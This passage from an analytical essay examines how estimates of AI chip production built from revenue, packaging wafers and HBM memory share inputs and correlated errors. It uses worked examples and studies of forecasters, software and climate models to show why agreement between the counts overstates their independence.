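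**Packaging yield.** An error in the assumed yield changes the packaging- and memory-based counts by the same percentage, so comparing those two can't reveal the error. When the assumed yield is lowered, a revenue count based on market prices stays at 3.0 million, and its gap from the other two counts reveals the error. A revenue count based on production costs falls to 2.72 million, because each working chip has to cover the cost of more scrapped parts. The three counts are then within about 5 percent of one another, even though the lower yield has reduced all of them by 9 to 14 percent.

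This risk was greater when Blackwell's packaging yield was low and uncertain. If the true yield in the example were 98 percent, close to what TSMC now reports, and an analyst assumed 93 percent, both physical counts would be only about 5 percent too low.

Raising the **HBM price** to $20 per gigabyte cuts the memory count by a quarter, from 3.0 million to 2.25 million. If the margin is fixed, the cost-based chip price also rises, from $32,000 to about $37,200, which lowers the revenue count to 2.58 million. The packaging count does not change.

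An analyst with only the revenue and memory counts could therefore find that they partly agree even if the HBM price was wrong. They would not agree very closely, because memory is less than half of the B200's production cost, while the HBM price applies to the whole memory count. Even Epoch's narrower range for the B200, $14 to $17 per gigabyte, gives memory counts from 3.21 million down to 2.65 million.

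Market prices do not always remove this link, since Epoch's B300 price includes a premium based partly on the cost of the extra memory.

### The size of the chip and the amount of memory

A larger interposer lowers the packaging count and raises the packaging cost of each chip, but the higher cost has little effect on the revenue count. If 14 packages fit on a wafer instead of 15, the packaging count falls by 7 percent, to 2.80 million. At $17,000 per wafer, each package costs $81 more. At an 80 percent margin, that adds about $400 to the price and lowers a revenue count built from costs by just over 1 percent. Both counts fall, but by such different amounts that an error in the assumed interposer size would still make them disagree.

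An error in die size has a similar effect, because a larger die costs more and needs a larger interposer. TechInsights has examined a real B200, so any such error for that chip should be small.

Memory per chip can affect all three counts. More memory makes the chip more expensive, uses more of the HBM supply and, if it needs additional stacks, makes the interposer larger. But the amount of memory in a known model is published, so analysts are much more likely to be wrong about which models a company made. That error changes the price, interposer size and memory they assume per chip.

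### Product mix

On average, a Blackwell chip costs more, takes up more of a packaging wafer and carries more memory than a Hopper chip. Assuming too high a share of Blackwells therefore lowers all three counts.

Suppose the company in the example really made 3.0 million chips, but 30 percent of them were H200s. An H200 sells for $25,000, has 141 gigabytes of memory and fits 27 to a wafer. To keep the example simple, both models have a packaging yield of 93 percent. An analyst who assumes that every chip is a B200 gets these counts:

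| | True average | Assumed for B200s only | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per chip | $29,900 | $32,000 | 2.80 million |
| Packages per wafer | 17.3 | 15 | 2.60 million |
| Memory per chip | 177 GB | 192 GB | 2.76 million |

All three counts are too low, by 7 to 13 percent. The revenue and memory counts differ by less than 2 percent, so the analyst might conclude that the packaging count is slightly wrong and settle on 2.8 million. Averaging all three would give 2.72 million, which is further from the true count. If the Hoppers were H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, the memory count would fall to 2.48 million.

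Epoch's quarterly figures show how quickly the real mix can change. Excluding the H20, Hoppers made up 39 percent of the chips Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025, and B200s made up the rest. By the third quarter, Hoppers had fallen to an eighth, and more than half of the chips were B300s.

An analyst might apply the later mix to the first quarter's 850,000 chips. With Epoch's single prices, and treating every Hopper as an H200, the analyst would get a revenue count of 711,000, a packaging count of 745,000 and a memory count of 618,000. All three are too low, the highest by 105,000, so the true total lies outside the 127,000-chip range between the highest and lowest counts.

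Over longer periods the mix is better known, but the remaining error can be even harder to see because the total may still be nearly right. According to Nvidia's disclosures, 3 million of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells it had shipped outside China through October 2025 were Blackwells, or 43 percent. Epoch AI compared those disclosures with a revenue model, which gave 2.54 million out of about 6.84 million, or 37 percent. Epoch suggests that the model may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, but it also considers other explanations.

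A difference of six percentage points would change the count by a small and almost equal amount on every route. If half of the Hoppers were H200s, using 43 percent instead of 37 would lower the revenue count by about 3 percent and the packaging and memory counts by about 4 percent each. Comparing the counts could not reveal this change, given their usual margins of error. However, a 4 percent error in the total would not matter for most purposes.

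**B200s and B300s.** Confusing these two models produces a very different pattern of errors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L packaging* explains that they share the early manufacturing steps that form the transistors. Both have two logic dies and eight memory stacks in a CoWoS-L package. The B300's stacks hold more memory but take up no more room on the interposer.

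Suppose the analyst in the original example, who estimated 3.0 million chips by each route, now assumes that half of them are B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory and an invented price of $37,000. The revenue count falls by 7 percent to 2.78 million and the memory count by 20 percent to 2.40 million, but the packaging count stays at 3.0 million. If the change was a mistake, the analyst would be able to tell from the gap between the packaging count and the other two.

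The revenue count could drop less than it would from the difference in chip prices alone. For the GB200, Nvidia supplied a complete board with the Blackwell chips, a central processor and other components. SemiAnalysis expected it to supply fewer of these parts for the GB300 and leave customers to buy the rest. The lost revenue from those parts would offset some of the B300's higher price.

Product mix is therefore a strong link between the routes when an analyst confuses two generations, and a weaker one when the analyst confuses versions of the same generation. The packaging count helps detect confusion between versions but offers little protection against confusion between generations.

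### Customer share

The packaging and memory counts both depend directly on a customer's share of supply, but one uses its share of packaging wafers and the other its share of HBM. Nvidia, for example, could buy 60 percent of packaging wafers and 69 percent of HBM by value. An error in one share need not affect the other unless an analyst uses the same percentage for both or calculates both from one chip count.

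Nvidia's share of packaging capacity can also push the packaging and revenue counts in opposite directions. To estimate the B200's packaging cost, Epoch AI allocates part of TSMC's CoWoS revenue based on Nvidia's share of capacity, then divides that amount by the number of Blackwells. Epoch puts the share at 63 to 70 percent. Using 70 percent instead of 63 raises the packaging count by 11 percent. It also adds roughly $120 to the estimated cost of each chip, which lowers a revenue count built from costs by about 2 percent.

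The same calculation also depends on an assumed chip count, because Epoch assumes that Nvidia will ship 4.5 million to 5.0 million Blackwells. A lower assumption spreads the same packaging cost over fewer chips, which raises the estimated cost of each chip and lowers the revenue-based count. This circularity has a weak effect, since assuming 10 percent fewer chips lowers the final count by only about 2 percent.

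The memory-based estimate is fully circular when an analyst takes the HBM share from Epoch AI's component estimates, because those start from Epoch's chip counts. Epoch warns in its FAQ that errors in the counts carry through to the component estimates. In the example, the 3.0 million chips from the revenue count would need $9.29 billion of HBM, which is 27 percent of a $35 billion market. Putting that share into the memory formula gives 3.0 million chips again.

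Changing the HBM price does not change the memory-based count. At $20 per gigabyte, the same 3.0 million chips need $12.39 billion of HBM, or 35 percent of the market, and the memory formula still returns 3.0 million. The result is also the same for any packaging yield or amount of memory. However, a mistake in the original selling price does change the memory count, which is why that link has a minus sign in the first table.

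Selling price can reach the packaging count in a similar way, through wafer allocations that a bank bases on its sales forecasts.

### Timing and inventory

In its component estimates, Epoch applies the eight-week delay before sale to memory as well as packaging. Ignoring the delay normally makes both the packaging and memory counts too high, because supply is growing. For chips sold in the third quarter of 2025, the error in the packaging count was 10 percent. The memory count would be 13 percent too high, based on Epoch's estimates of the HBM market and assuming that Nvidia's share stayed constant. The revenue count would not change.

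Two quarters earlier, in the first quarter of 2025, the same mistake would have pushed the two physical counts in opposite directions. Packaging capacity was growing, so ignoring the delay would have made the packaging count about 13 percent too high. The HBM market shrank that quarter, after the Chinese stockpiling of late 2024, so the memory count would have been 9 percent too low. The resulting gap between the two counts would have been more than 20 percent, compared with almost none two quarters later.

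Both physical routes also count unsold chips. The H200s reportedly in Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 equaled about 16 percent of the chips Epoch estimates Nvidia sold that year. Failing to subtract them would make both physical counts of chips sold too high by the same number, but would not affect the revenue count.

Correcting for inventory can bring back inputs that the formulas leave out. Nvidia reports its stock in dollars, valued at production cost, so Epoch divides by an estimated cost per chip, which depends on die yield, packaging yield and HBM price. Suppose the company in the example holds $1.28 billion of finished B200s, or 200,000 chips at $6,400 each. If HBM costs $20 per gigabyte, each chip costs about $7,430 and the stock is only 172,000 chips. The analyst then subtracts 28,000 fewer chips from the packaging count, which raises the estimate of chips sold by about 1 percent.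 A higher HBM price therefore slightly raises the packaging count when it is corrected this way, but still sharply lowers the memory count.

### Inputs from the same research firms

Even inputs that look unrelated in the formulas may come from the same supplier. SemiAnalysis provides much of Epoch's evidence on H100 and GB200 prices, the estimates of memory wafer starts behind Epoch's 2026 forecast for Nvidia, and the most detailed figures for Huawei's Ascend chips. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a dataset sold to chip companies and investors, also covers packaging wafers, package sizes, yields and HBM prices. The firm describes each part as "reconciled against the others". This suits customers who want one consistent forecast, but it means that a price and a wafer count from the dataset are not independent evidence. Morgan Stanley also supplies inputs to two routes. SemiMedia relayed its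 forecast of Nvidia's packaging wafers for 2026, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* used its estimate of about $55,000 for each Rubin chip. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of HBM spending, forecast CoWoS capacity, and expected Blackwell's larger interposers to reduce the number of packages per wafer. Inputs from the same supplier don't necessarily share an error, since a firm might learn prices from buyers and wafer counts from equipment makers. But if the firm misjudged how quickly Nvidia was moving from Hopper to Blackwell, the mistake could affect its price, packaging and memory figures together, and an analyst who took one input from each group would have trouble noticing.

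## How much is agreement worth when the errors are correlated?

If the errors in three chip counts were unrelated, all three would reach the same wrong number only by coincidence. But when the counts share inputs, one mistake in a shared input can throw all three off together. The value of agreement therefore depends on how much of each count's error is shared.

### Splitting the error in two

Each estimate is a sum of three parts:

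estimate = true count + shared error + route-specific error

Suppose a company made 1,000,000 chips, and a shared wrong assumption raises all three estimates by 150,000. Each estimate also has its own error.

| Route | Shared error | Route-specific error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +150,000 | +40,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Packaging | +150,000 | −70,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Memory | +150,000 | +60,000 | 1,210,000 |

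The average is 1,160,000. The route-specific errors largely cancel, leaving 10,000, but the whole shared error remains because every count contains it. In general, averaging n estimates divides the typical size of the route-specific error by the square root of n and leaves the shared error unchanged.

Subtracting one estimate from another does the reverse, because the shared error of 150,000 cancels. The revenue count is 110,000 above the packaging count, which is the difference between their separate errors of +40,000 and −70,000. The gap would still be 110,000 if the shared error were zero or if it made every count 500,000 too low, so a small gap is no evidence that the shared error is small.

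Even the route-specific errors may not have cancelled when the gap is small. If both routes are 70,000 too high, there is no gap, but their average is also 70,000 too high. The average is exactly right if one route is 70,000 too high and the other 70,000 too low, even though the gap is then 140,000. If the errors follow a bell curve and both routes are equally accurate, the size of a single gap is no guide to the accuracy of the average. Small gaps quarter after quarter are more informative because they suggest that the route-specific errors are usually small, but they still can't be used to detect an error that both routes share equally.

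### How many independent estimates are three counts worth?

Chip counts come from multiplying and dividing, so their errors are easier to express as percentages. Suppose each route has a typical error of 20 percent, meaning that about two-thirds of its estimates fall within 20 percent of the truth. If the shared part of that error is 15 percentage points, the route-specific part is about 13 points rather than 5, because the two parts sometimes offset each other and it is their squares that add up (15² + 13.2² ≈ 20²).

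The correlation between the errors of two routes, written ρ (rho), is the shared part's fraction of the squared error:

ρ = 15² ÷ 20² = 225 ÷ 400 = 0.56

A correlation of 0 would mean the errors are unrelated, and 1 would mean they are identical. Averaging the three counts divides the squared route-specific error, 175, by three but leaves the shared 225 unchanged. The total is 283, and its square root gives the average a typical error of 17 percent, compared with 12 percent if the errors were independent.

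Independent estimates reduce the squared error in proportion to their number. A single count has a squared error of 400 and the average has 283, so the three counts are worth 400 ÷ 283, or 1.4 independent ones. The general formula for the effective number of independent estimates comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

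It assumes that all the estimates are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Adding more estimates of the same kind soon stops helping.

| Routes | Effective number | Error of the average | Error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 17% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 16% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 16% | 6% |
| No limit | 1.8 | 15% | 0% |

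The effective number of independent routes cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1.8 here. Clemen and Winkler described such upper bounds as "remarkably low". An analyst would gain far more from better information about the shared input than from adding routes. Halving the shared error to 7.5 points would cut the error of the three-route average to 11 percent, which no number of extra routes could do.

For three counts with correlated errors that average 3.0 million chips, the 90 percent interval is about 2.2 million to 3.8 million. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would report 2.4 million to 3.6 million.

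The 15 points are an illustration, since the correlation between the errors in real chip counts is unknown. Three counts would be worth 2.0 independent ones if the shared part were 10 of the 20 points, and 1.1 if it were 18.

The counts can agree more closely even as their effective number falls. If better data cut the route-specific error from 13 points to 5, the three counts would usually be much closer together, and the typical error of each would fall from 20 percent to 16. But the correlation between their errors would rise to 0.9, so the three counts would be equivalent to only 1.07 independent ones, and averaging them would barely reduce the error.

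Studies of human forecasters suggest that high correlations are common. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If their errors were also correlated at 0.60, the 13 *Time* forecasters together would be worth 1.6 independent ones. Their errors may have been less correlated, because forecasts also move together when they all follow the truth.

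*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert forecasts with the true answers once they were known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging across people usually improved accuracy much more than averaging across methods. One analyst who works out all three chip counts is in the position of one expert using three methods, although that study asked people to estimate correlations, so its result may not carry over to chips.

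### When the shared error affects the routes unequally

An error in a shared input, such as packaging yield, often affects the counts by different amounts. Suppose the shared error is 15 points in the packaging and memory counts but only 5 points in the revenue count, and each count also has about 13 points of error of its own. The revenue count alone has a typical error of 14.1 percent. Averaging all three equally barely reduces the error, to 13.9 percent. Giving the revenue count two-thirds of the weight and the others one-sixth each lowers it to 12.5 percent. To choose those weights, though, an analyst has to know which count the shared error affects least.

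Part of the shared error now appears in the gap between the counts. A shared error that makes the packaging and memory counts 15 percent too high makes the revenue count only 5 percent too high, which opens a gap of 10 points. But the route-specific errors typically move that gap by 16 points in either direction, so a single comparison would often miss the shared error. Repeating the comparison every quarter helps only if the route-specific errors vary from quarter to quarter, which they won't if the analyst uses the same wrong prices and wafer allocations each time.

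A shared mistake is much less harmful when it pushes two counts in opposite directions. If it makes one count 15 percent too high and the other 15 percent too low, it cancels in the average, and the remaining error is about 9 percent. The correlation is −0.56, and by the formula the two counts are worth 4.6 independent ones. Mistaking H100s for AMD's MI300Xs pushes the revenue and memory counts in opposite directions.

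### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis is that diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. One common definition is that two sources are diverse if they do not share reasons for being unreliable.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), and in a book the next year, found cases where the thesis fails. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or gives random answers, and the user does not know which. Two positive reports from one instrument can then support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments. A random instrument would often contradict itself, so consistent answers are evidence that the instrument works. This benefit outweighs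 the benefit of independence when the following condition holds:

(1 − chance of being reliable) × (1 − chance that a random answer is positive) > ½

The exception arises when the user has little trust in the instrument and an unreliable instrument would rarely give a positive result.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science rarely give random answers. An economist who runs the same calculation twice on unsuitable data gets the same misleading answer both times. Claveau also used the example of the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment would have reassured few physicists, because they suspected a fixed but unknown bias. A second experiment, ICARUS, was more useful because it shared OPERA's neutrino beam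 but had its own detector, and the fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

In Claveau's model, an unreliable source always leans the same way, so a second report from it adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice. The table compares this model with Claveau's simplified version of Bovens and Hartmann's model for a hypothesis that starts with a 50 percent chance of being true. In the low-trust column, the source has a 10 percent chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 20 percent chance of giving a positive report. In the higher-trust column, these chances are 60 and 50 percent.

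| Evidence | Low trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 61% | 80% |
| Two from one source, random if unreliable | 79% | 88% |
| Two from one source, fixed bias if unreliable | 61% | 80% |
| Two from independent sources | 71% | 94% |

The exception appears only in the low-trust column, where the random source reaches 79 percent and the independent sources reach 71.

When Claveau then allowed sources to be partly independent, some exceptions returned. They occurred only when a source had less than about an 18 percent chance of being reliable, and they covered 10.3 percent of the possible combinations of trust and bias, compared with 15.3 percent in Bovens and Hartmann's model. These exceptions are disputed because they disappear under a different measure of partial independence.

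Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found that when sources test different consequences of a hypothesis, more variety could weaken support for it, even if the sources were probably reliable. They concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* used a model in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not always biased in the same direction. The thesis still failed in some cases, but it held in most realistic ones.

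Errors in chip counts are usually better described as a fixed bias. Using the same assumed HBM price in a second estimate does not test whether the price is right. Bovens and Hartmann's exception could apply to an anonymous supplier whose reliability is unknown. If the supplier gives matching wafer figures in separate interviews, that is some evidence that the supplier is not guessing, though it is weaker if the supplier remembers the first answer or is repeating someone else's wrong figure.

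Very close agreement can also be suspicious. Three independent counts with typical errors of 20 percent would all fall within 5 percentage points of one another less than 2 percent of the time. Even with 15 points of shared error, they would do so only about 4 percent of the time. An analyst who regularly gets matches this close has probably overestimated the route-specific errors or, knowingly or not, adjusted one count to fit another.

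### Programs that failed together

Errors can also be correlated when people work separately. Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. If each version failed independently, two would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities.

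Each student wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

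Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent.

The difference is even larger for cases in which three or more programs failed at once. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply fewer than one such case in the million tests. There were 704, including two in which eight programs failed.

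About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification for the cosine mistake. Similar teaching was not an obvious explanation for the shared faults either, because every one in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

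The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. In a follow-up study of the shared faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in working conditions would do little to prevent them.

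The experiment suggests that a list of shared inputs will probably understate the correlation between chip counts. Two analysts with no data in common could still both mistake dies for packages, or both assume that Nvidia moved to a new generation more slowly than it did.

The separate, heavily tested program was essential to the experiment. According to Knight and Leveson, researchers in two earlier studies had assumed an answer was correct whenever both of their programs agreed on it. That test could not have found a mistake that both programs made.

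### Climate models that share code and errors

Climate scientists face a problem closer to that of chip analysts, because they combine numerical estimates from models with known links. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews how researchers have tried to measure those links. Modelling groups read the same literature, test their models against the same data and sometimes copy sections of code. One study it covers found that sharing even a single component, such as the ocean or sea ice model, made two models' results measurably more similar.

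If the models' errors were independent, the average would move steadily closer to the observed climate as more models were added. Another study in the review found that this did not appear to happen with an earlier collection of models.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a collection of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They compared the models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, and mapped where each model was wrong. When they included the error pattern common to all the models, the 24 were equivalent to only three or four independent ones. When they removed that pattern, the number rose to about 7.5 by one method and 9 by another.

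These numbers are not directly comparable with the 1.4 for chip counts. The figure of three or four came from a method that measures how many distinct error patterns the models have, whereas Clemen and Winkler's formula measures how precise the models' average is. If every pair of 24 models had a correlation of 0.5, the first method would give 3.6 and the formula only 1.9.

The larger figures, 7.5 and 9, show why it is risky to judge independence from differences alone. Removing the common pattern made the models look more independent than they were, and subtracting one chip count from another has much the same effect. Pennell and Reichler could find the common pattern only because they had observations to compare the models with.

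Averaging can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated. RealClimate (2018), a site run by climate scientists, noted that the average of all the climate models is generally more accurate than any single model. For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommended averaging one model from each institution, but leaving out near-copies from different institutions and keeping distinct models from the same one. A chip analyst could similarly count several forecasts from one research firm, and news reports that repeat its figures, as a single source.

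Abramowitz and colleagues also pointed out that models should agree where observations have settled the matter, so only the uncertain parts need to be independent. Two chip counts can both use the B200's published 192 gigabytes of memory without sharing an error from it, because the figure is correct.

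## Do published cross-checks compare independent estimates?

The most detailed published cross-check of AI chip counts comes from Epoch AI, which runs the packaging and memory calculations in reverse. It takes its own chip counts, most of which come from revenue, and calculates how many packaging wafers and how much HBM those chips needed. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the results for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI compares some of these results with estimates from banks and research firms. It calls the outside estimates independent, but most of the firms do not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

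The conversions are the packaging and memory formulas turned around:

packaging wafers = chips made ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips made × memory per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Estimates that imply similar numbers of wafers can still differ in the number of chips. Comparing wafers tests the chip count, packages per wafer and yield together, and errors in them can cancel. For example, one million Hoppers, at 27 per wafer and a 97 percent yield, need about 38,200 wafers. If only 24 fit on a wafer, 900,000 Hoppers at the same yield need almost the same number, about 38,700.

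"Chips made" also includes unsold Nvidia chips, which Epoch adds to the sales figures. The 700,000 H200s in stock, a number that comes from one Reuters report, account for about 27,000 of the 377,000 wafers that Epoch estimates for Nvidia in 2025, or 7 percent.

### Packaging wafers

Epoch AI takes most of its outside wafer figures from JPMorgan. The table adds Morgan Stanley's, from Chan and colleagues.

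| | Epoch AI | JPMorgan | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | | 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 68,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 85,000 |

The banks' figures in the Google rows cover everything Broadcom orders, and Morgan Stanley's 2025 figure for Nvidia includes 35,000 wafers packaged outside TSMC.

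The 2024 estimates for Nvidia from Epoch and JPMorgan are less than 3 percent apart. Nvidia was still making mostly Hoppers that year, so the number of packages per wafer and the yield were fairly well known, and the comparison mainly tests the chip count. How much the match supports that count depends on where JPMorgan got its figure of 192,000 wafers. If suppliers told the bank how many wafers Nvidia was using, the match is good evidence for the count. If the bank worked back from Nvidia's expected sales, both counts are based on revenue.

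JPMorgan does not say whether its chip and wafer estimates are independent, but an older forecast suggests that its analysts made them together. TrendForce reported in 2023 that the bank expected Nvidia to take 60 percent of CoWoS demand that year, and TSMC to make 1.8 million to 1.9 million H100s. For 2024, the bank projected enough capacity for 4.1 million to 4.2 million. It is unclear which estimate the analysts derived from the other.

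Epoch's estimates for AMD are 6 to 9 percent above JPMorgan's, a smaller gap than one would expect given how little AMD discloses about its AI chip revenue. Morgan Stanley's figures are lower than JPMorgan's for 2024 and higher for 2025, and they differ from JPMorgan's by more than Epoch's do.

The clearest mismatch is for Google, where Epoch's wafer estimate is 27 percent below JPMorgan's for 2024 and 16 percent below for 2025. Epoch points out that Broadcom's wafers could include chips for other customers, such as Meta. Meta accounted for about 12 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2024. As a rough correction, taking 12 percent off JPMorgan's figure for that year leaves 62,000 wafers, still a fifth more than Epoch's 51,000. For 2025, taking off 10 percent for other customers leaves 86,000, only 7 percent more than Epoch's figure.

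Other customers could therefore explain most of the 2025 gap but less than half of the 2024 gap. An error in the assumed Broadcom margin could explain the rest. A margin of 52 percent instead of 60 would lower the estimated TPU price enough to raise the 2024 count by a fifth. A 52 percent margin is within Epoch's plausible range, although Broadcom's chief executive was hinting at higher margins in early 2024. JPMorgan may also have assigned Broadcom too many wafers. A third firm, Global Semi Research, estimated 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost exactly Epoch's figure, but this one match does not resolve the disagreement with JPMorgan.

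Epoch also compares its estimates of capacity shares with customer shares posted on the industry site SemiWiki. In *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, Nenni gives Nvidia 63 percent of CoWoS demand in 2025, Broadcom 13 percent and AMD 8 percent. Epoch's estimates are 58.5 percent for Nvidia, about 13 percent for Google and 8.6 percent for AMD.

Epoch calculates its shares by dividing by capacity figures from the same post. If those figures are too low, all of Epoch's shares are too high. The two sets of shares could still disagree, but one source supplies both an input to the calculation and a test of the result.

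The two sets of shares also have different denominators. Nenni's are shares of demand and add up to about 100 percent. Epoch's are shares of capacity, and its four designers use only 87 percent of that capacity. Nvidia's share of the wafers TSMC processed was 67 percent if the other 13 percent of capacity was idle, and 58.5 percent if other customers used all of it. Nenni's 63 percent is in the middle of that range, but almost any figure in the range would have looked like a match.

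Nenni's figures are also forecasts. SemiMedia (2025) reported the same shares and capacity figures on January 3, 2025, when TSMC had packaged almost none of that year's chips. The figures show how much capacity the industry expected Nvidia to use, and Nvidia's actual use could have been quite different.

Amazon is the one missing from Epoch's list of comparisons with outside wafer estimates. The shares Epoch gives other companies leave about 7 percent of TSMC's 2025 capacity for Amazon, or 45,000 to 50,000 wafers, while Chan and colleagues assign it 65,000. The chip count is unlikely to be the main problem, because Epoch takes it from Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2s. The difference more likely comes from packages per wafer or from Morgan Stanley's allocation. A comparison with Amazon would therefore be a useful test of Epoch's conversion.

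### Shares of HBM

For memory, Epoch compares its estimates with TrendForce's for 2025.

| Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

Nvidia's share matches best, but the other differences amount to many chips. Three percent of a $35 billion market is about $1 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for about 240,000 of AMD's MI350s, which carry 288 gigabytes each.

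TrendForce's shares may also start from chip counts. The contents list of its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) labels the breakdown of HBM demand by chip maker "Based on Chip Shipments". Later that month, TrendForce (2025) estimated that Nvidia had about 70 percent of the AI chip market. If TrendForce multiplies its own shipment estimates by the memory in each chip, as Epoch does, the match is between two chip counts and doesn't use memory makers' sales records. TrendForce may get those shipments from suppliers, revenue or both.

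Even a good match would not necessarily confirm Nvidia's chip count, because Epoch has to assume an HBM price. With 10 percent more chips and a 10 percent lower price, Nvidia's share would still be 69 percent.

For Google, the comparison hardly tests the chip count at all. Because Epoch's TPU count already depends on production cost, multiplying it by the cost of the memory in each chip makes the count drop out:

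Google's HBM spending = TPU spending × (1 − Broadcom's margin) × memory's share of production cost

With $12 billion of TPU spending and a 60 percent margin, production costs are $4.8 billion. Memory was 58 percent of the cost of the hypothetical TPU used earlier, which implies $2.8 billion of memory spending, or 8 percent of the HBM market. If HBM costs $20 per gigabyte instead of $15, the estimated number of TPUs falls by 16 percent, but Google's share of HBM rises only to 9 percent. Both results are very close to TrendForce's 9 percent.

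Packaging and memory figures from the same bank can be even more closely linked. Chan and colleagues calculate HBM demand for 2026 by multiplying each wafer allocation by chips per wafer and gigabytes per chip. For the B300, 390,000 wafers give 1.57 billion gigabytes. If the wafer allocation is 10 percent too high, the memory figure is also 10 percent too high, and the two would still agree perfectly.

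SK Hynix's accounts allow a comparison that needs no outside chip count. TrendForce, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that one customer paid SK Hynix about ₩10.9 trillion in 2024 and almost the same amount in the first half of 2025. SK Hynix did not name the customer, but industry insiders think it was Nvidia. At about 1,360 won to the dollar, the 2024 figure is $8 billion. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used about $8.4 billion of HBM that year.

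The two amounts are consistent, but they leave only $400 million for HBM from Micron and Samsung. Epoch's estimate may be slightly low, or the customer's payments may have included ordinary memory or HBM for later use. The payments are still better evidence than another analyst's market-share estimate because they come from a supplier's records.

### Total supply and the "Other" category

The strongest argument for these checks is that chip designers cannot use more packaging or memory than exists. Epoch's chip counts for 2025 imply that the four designers used 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of the HBM market. If the conversions are right, packaging capacity limits the true number of chips to about 15 percent above Epoch's count, and memory supply limits it to about 11 percent above.

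This limit is only as reliable as the supply estimate. The low and high ends of Epoch's year-end capacity figures give 600,000 to 690,000 wafers for 2025, which puts the limit 7 to 23 percent above Epoch's count. The limit also restricts only how far Epoch could have undercounted chips. If Epoch has counted too many, the true use of capacity is below 87 percent, which is still within the limit.

The checks are also more credible because the estimates match for several designers at once. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips mainly from market reports and Google's from production costs, and it has to separate AMD's AI revenue from its server processor revenue, so one mistake would not easily distort all three estimates in the same way. Epoch's wafer estimates are also higher than JPMorgan's for AMD but lower for Nvidia and Google. If Epoch had assumed packaging yields that were far too low for every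 designer, its estimates would tend to be higher than JPMorgan's for all three, unless JPMorgan assumed the same yields.

The matches provide fewer independent checks than they appear to, because JPMorgan supplies five of the wafer comparisons and TrendForce supplies all four HBM shares. Shares of the same market also depend on each other, since a higher share for Nvidia leaves less for other companies.

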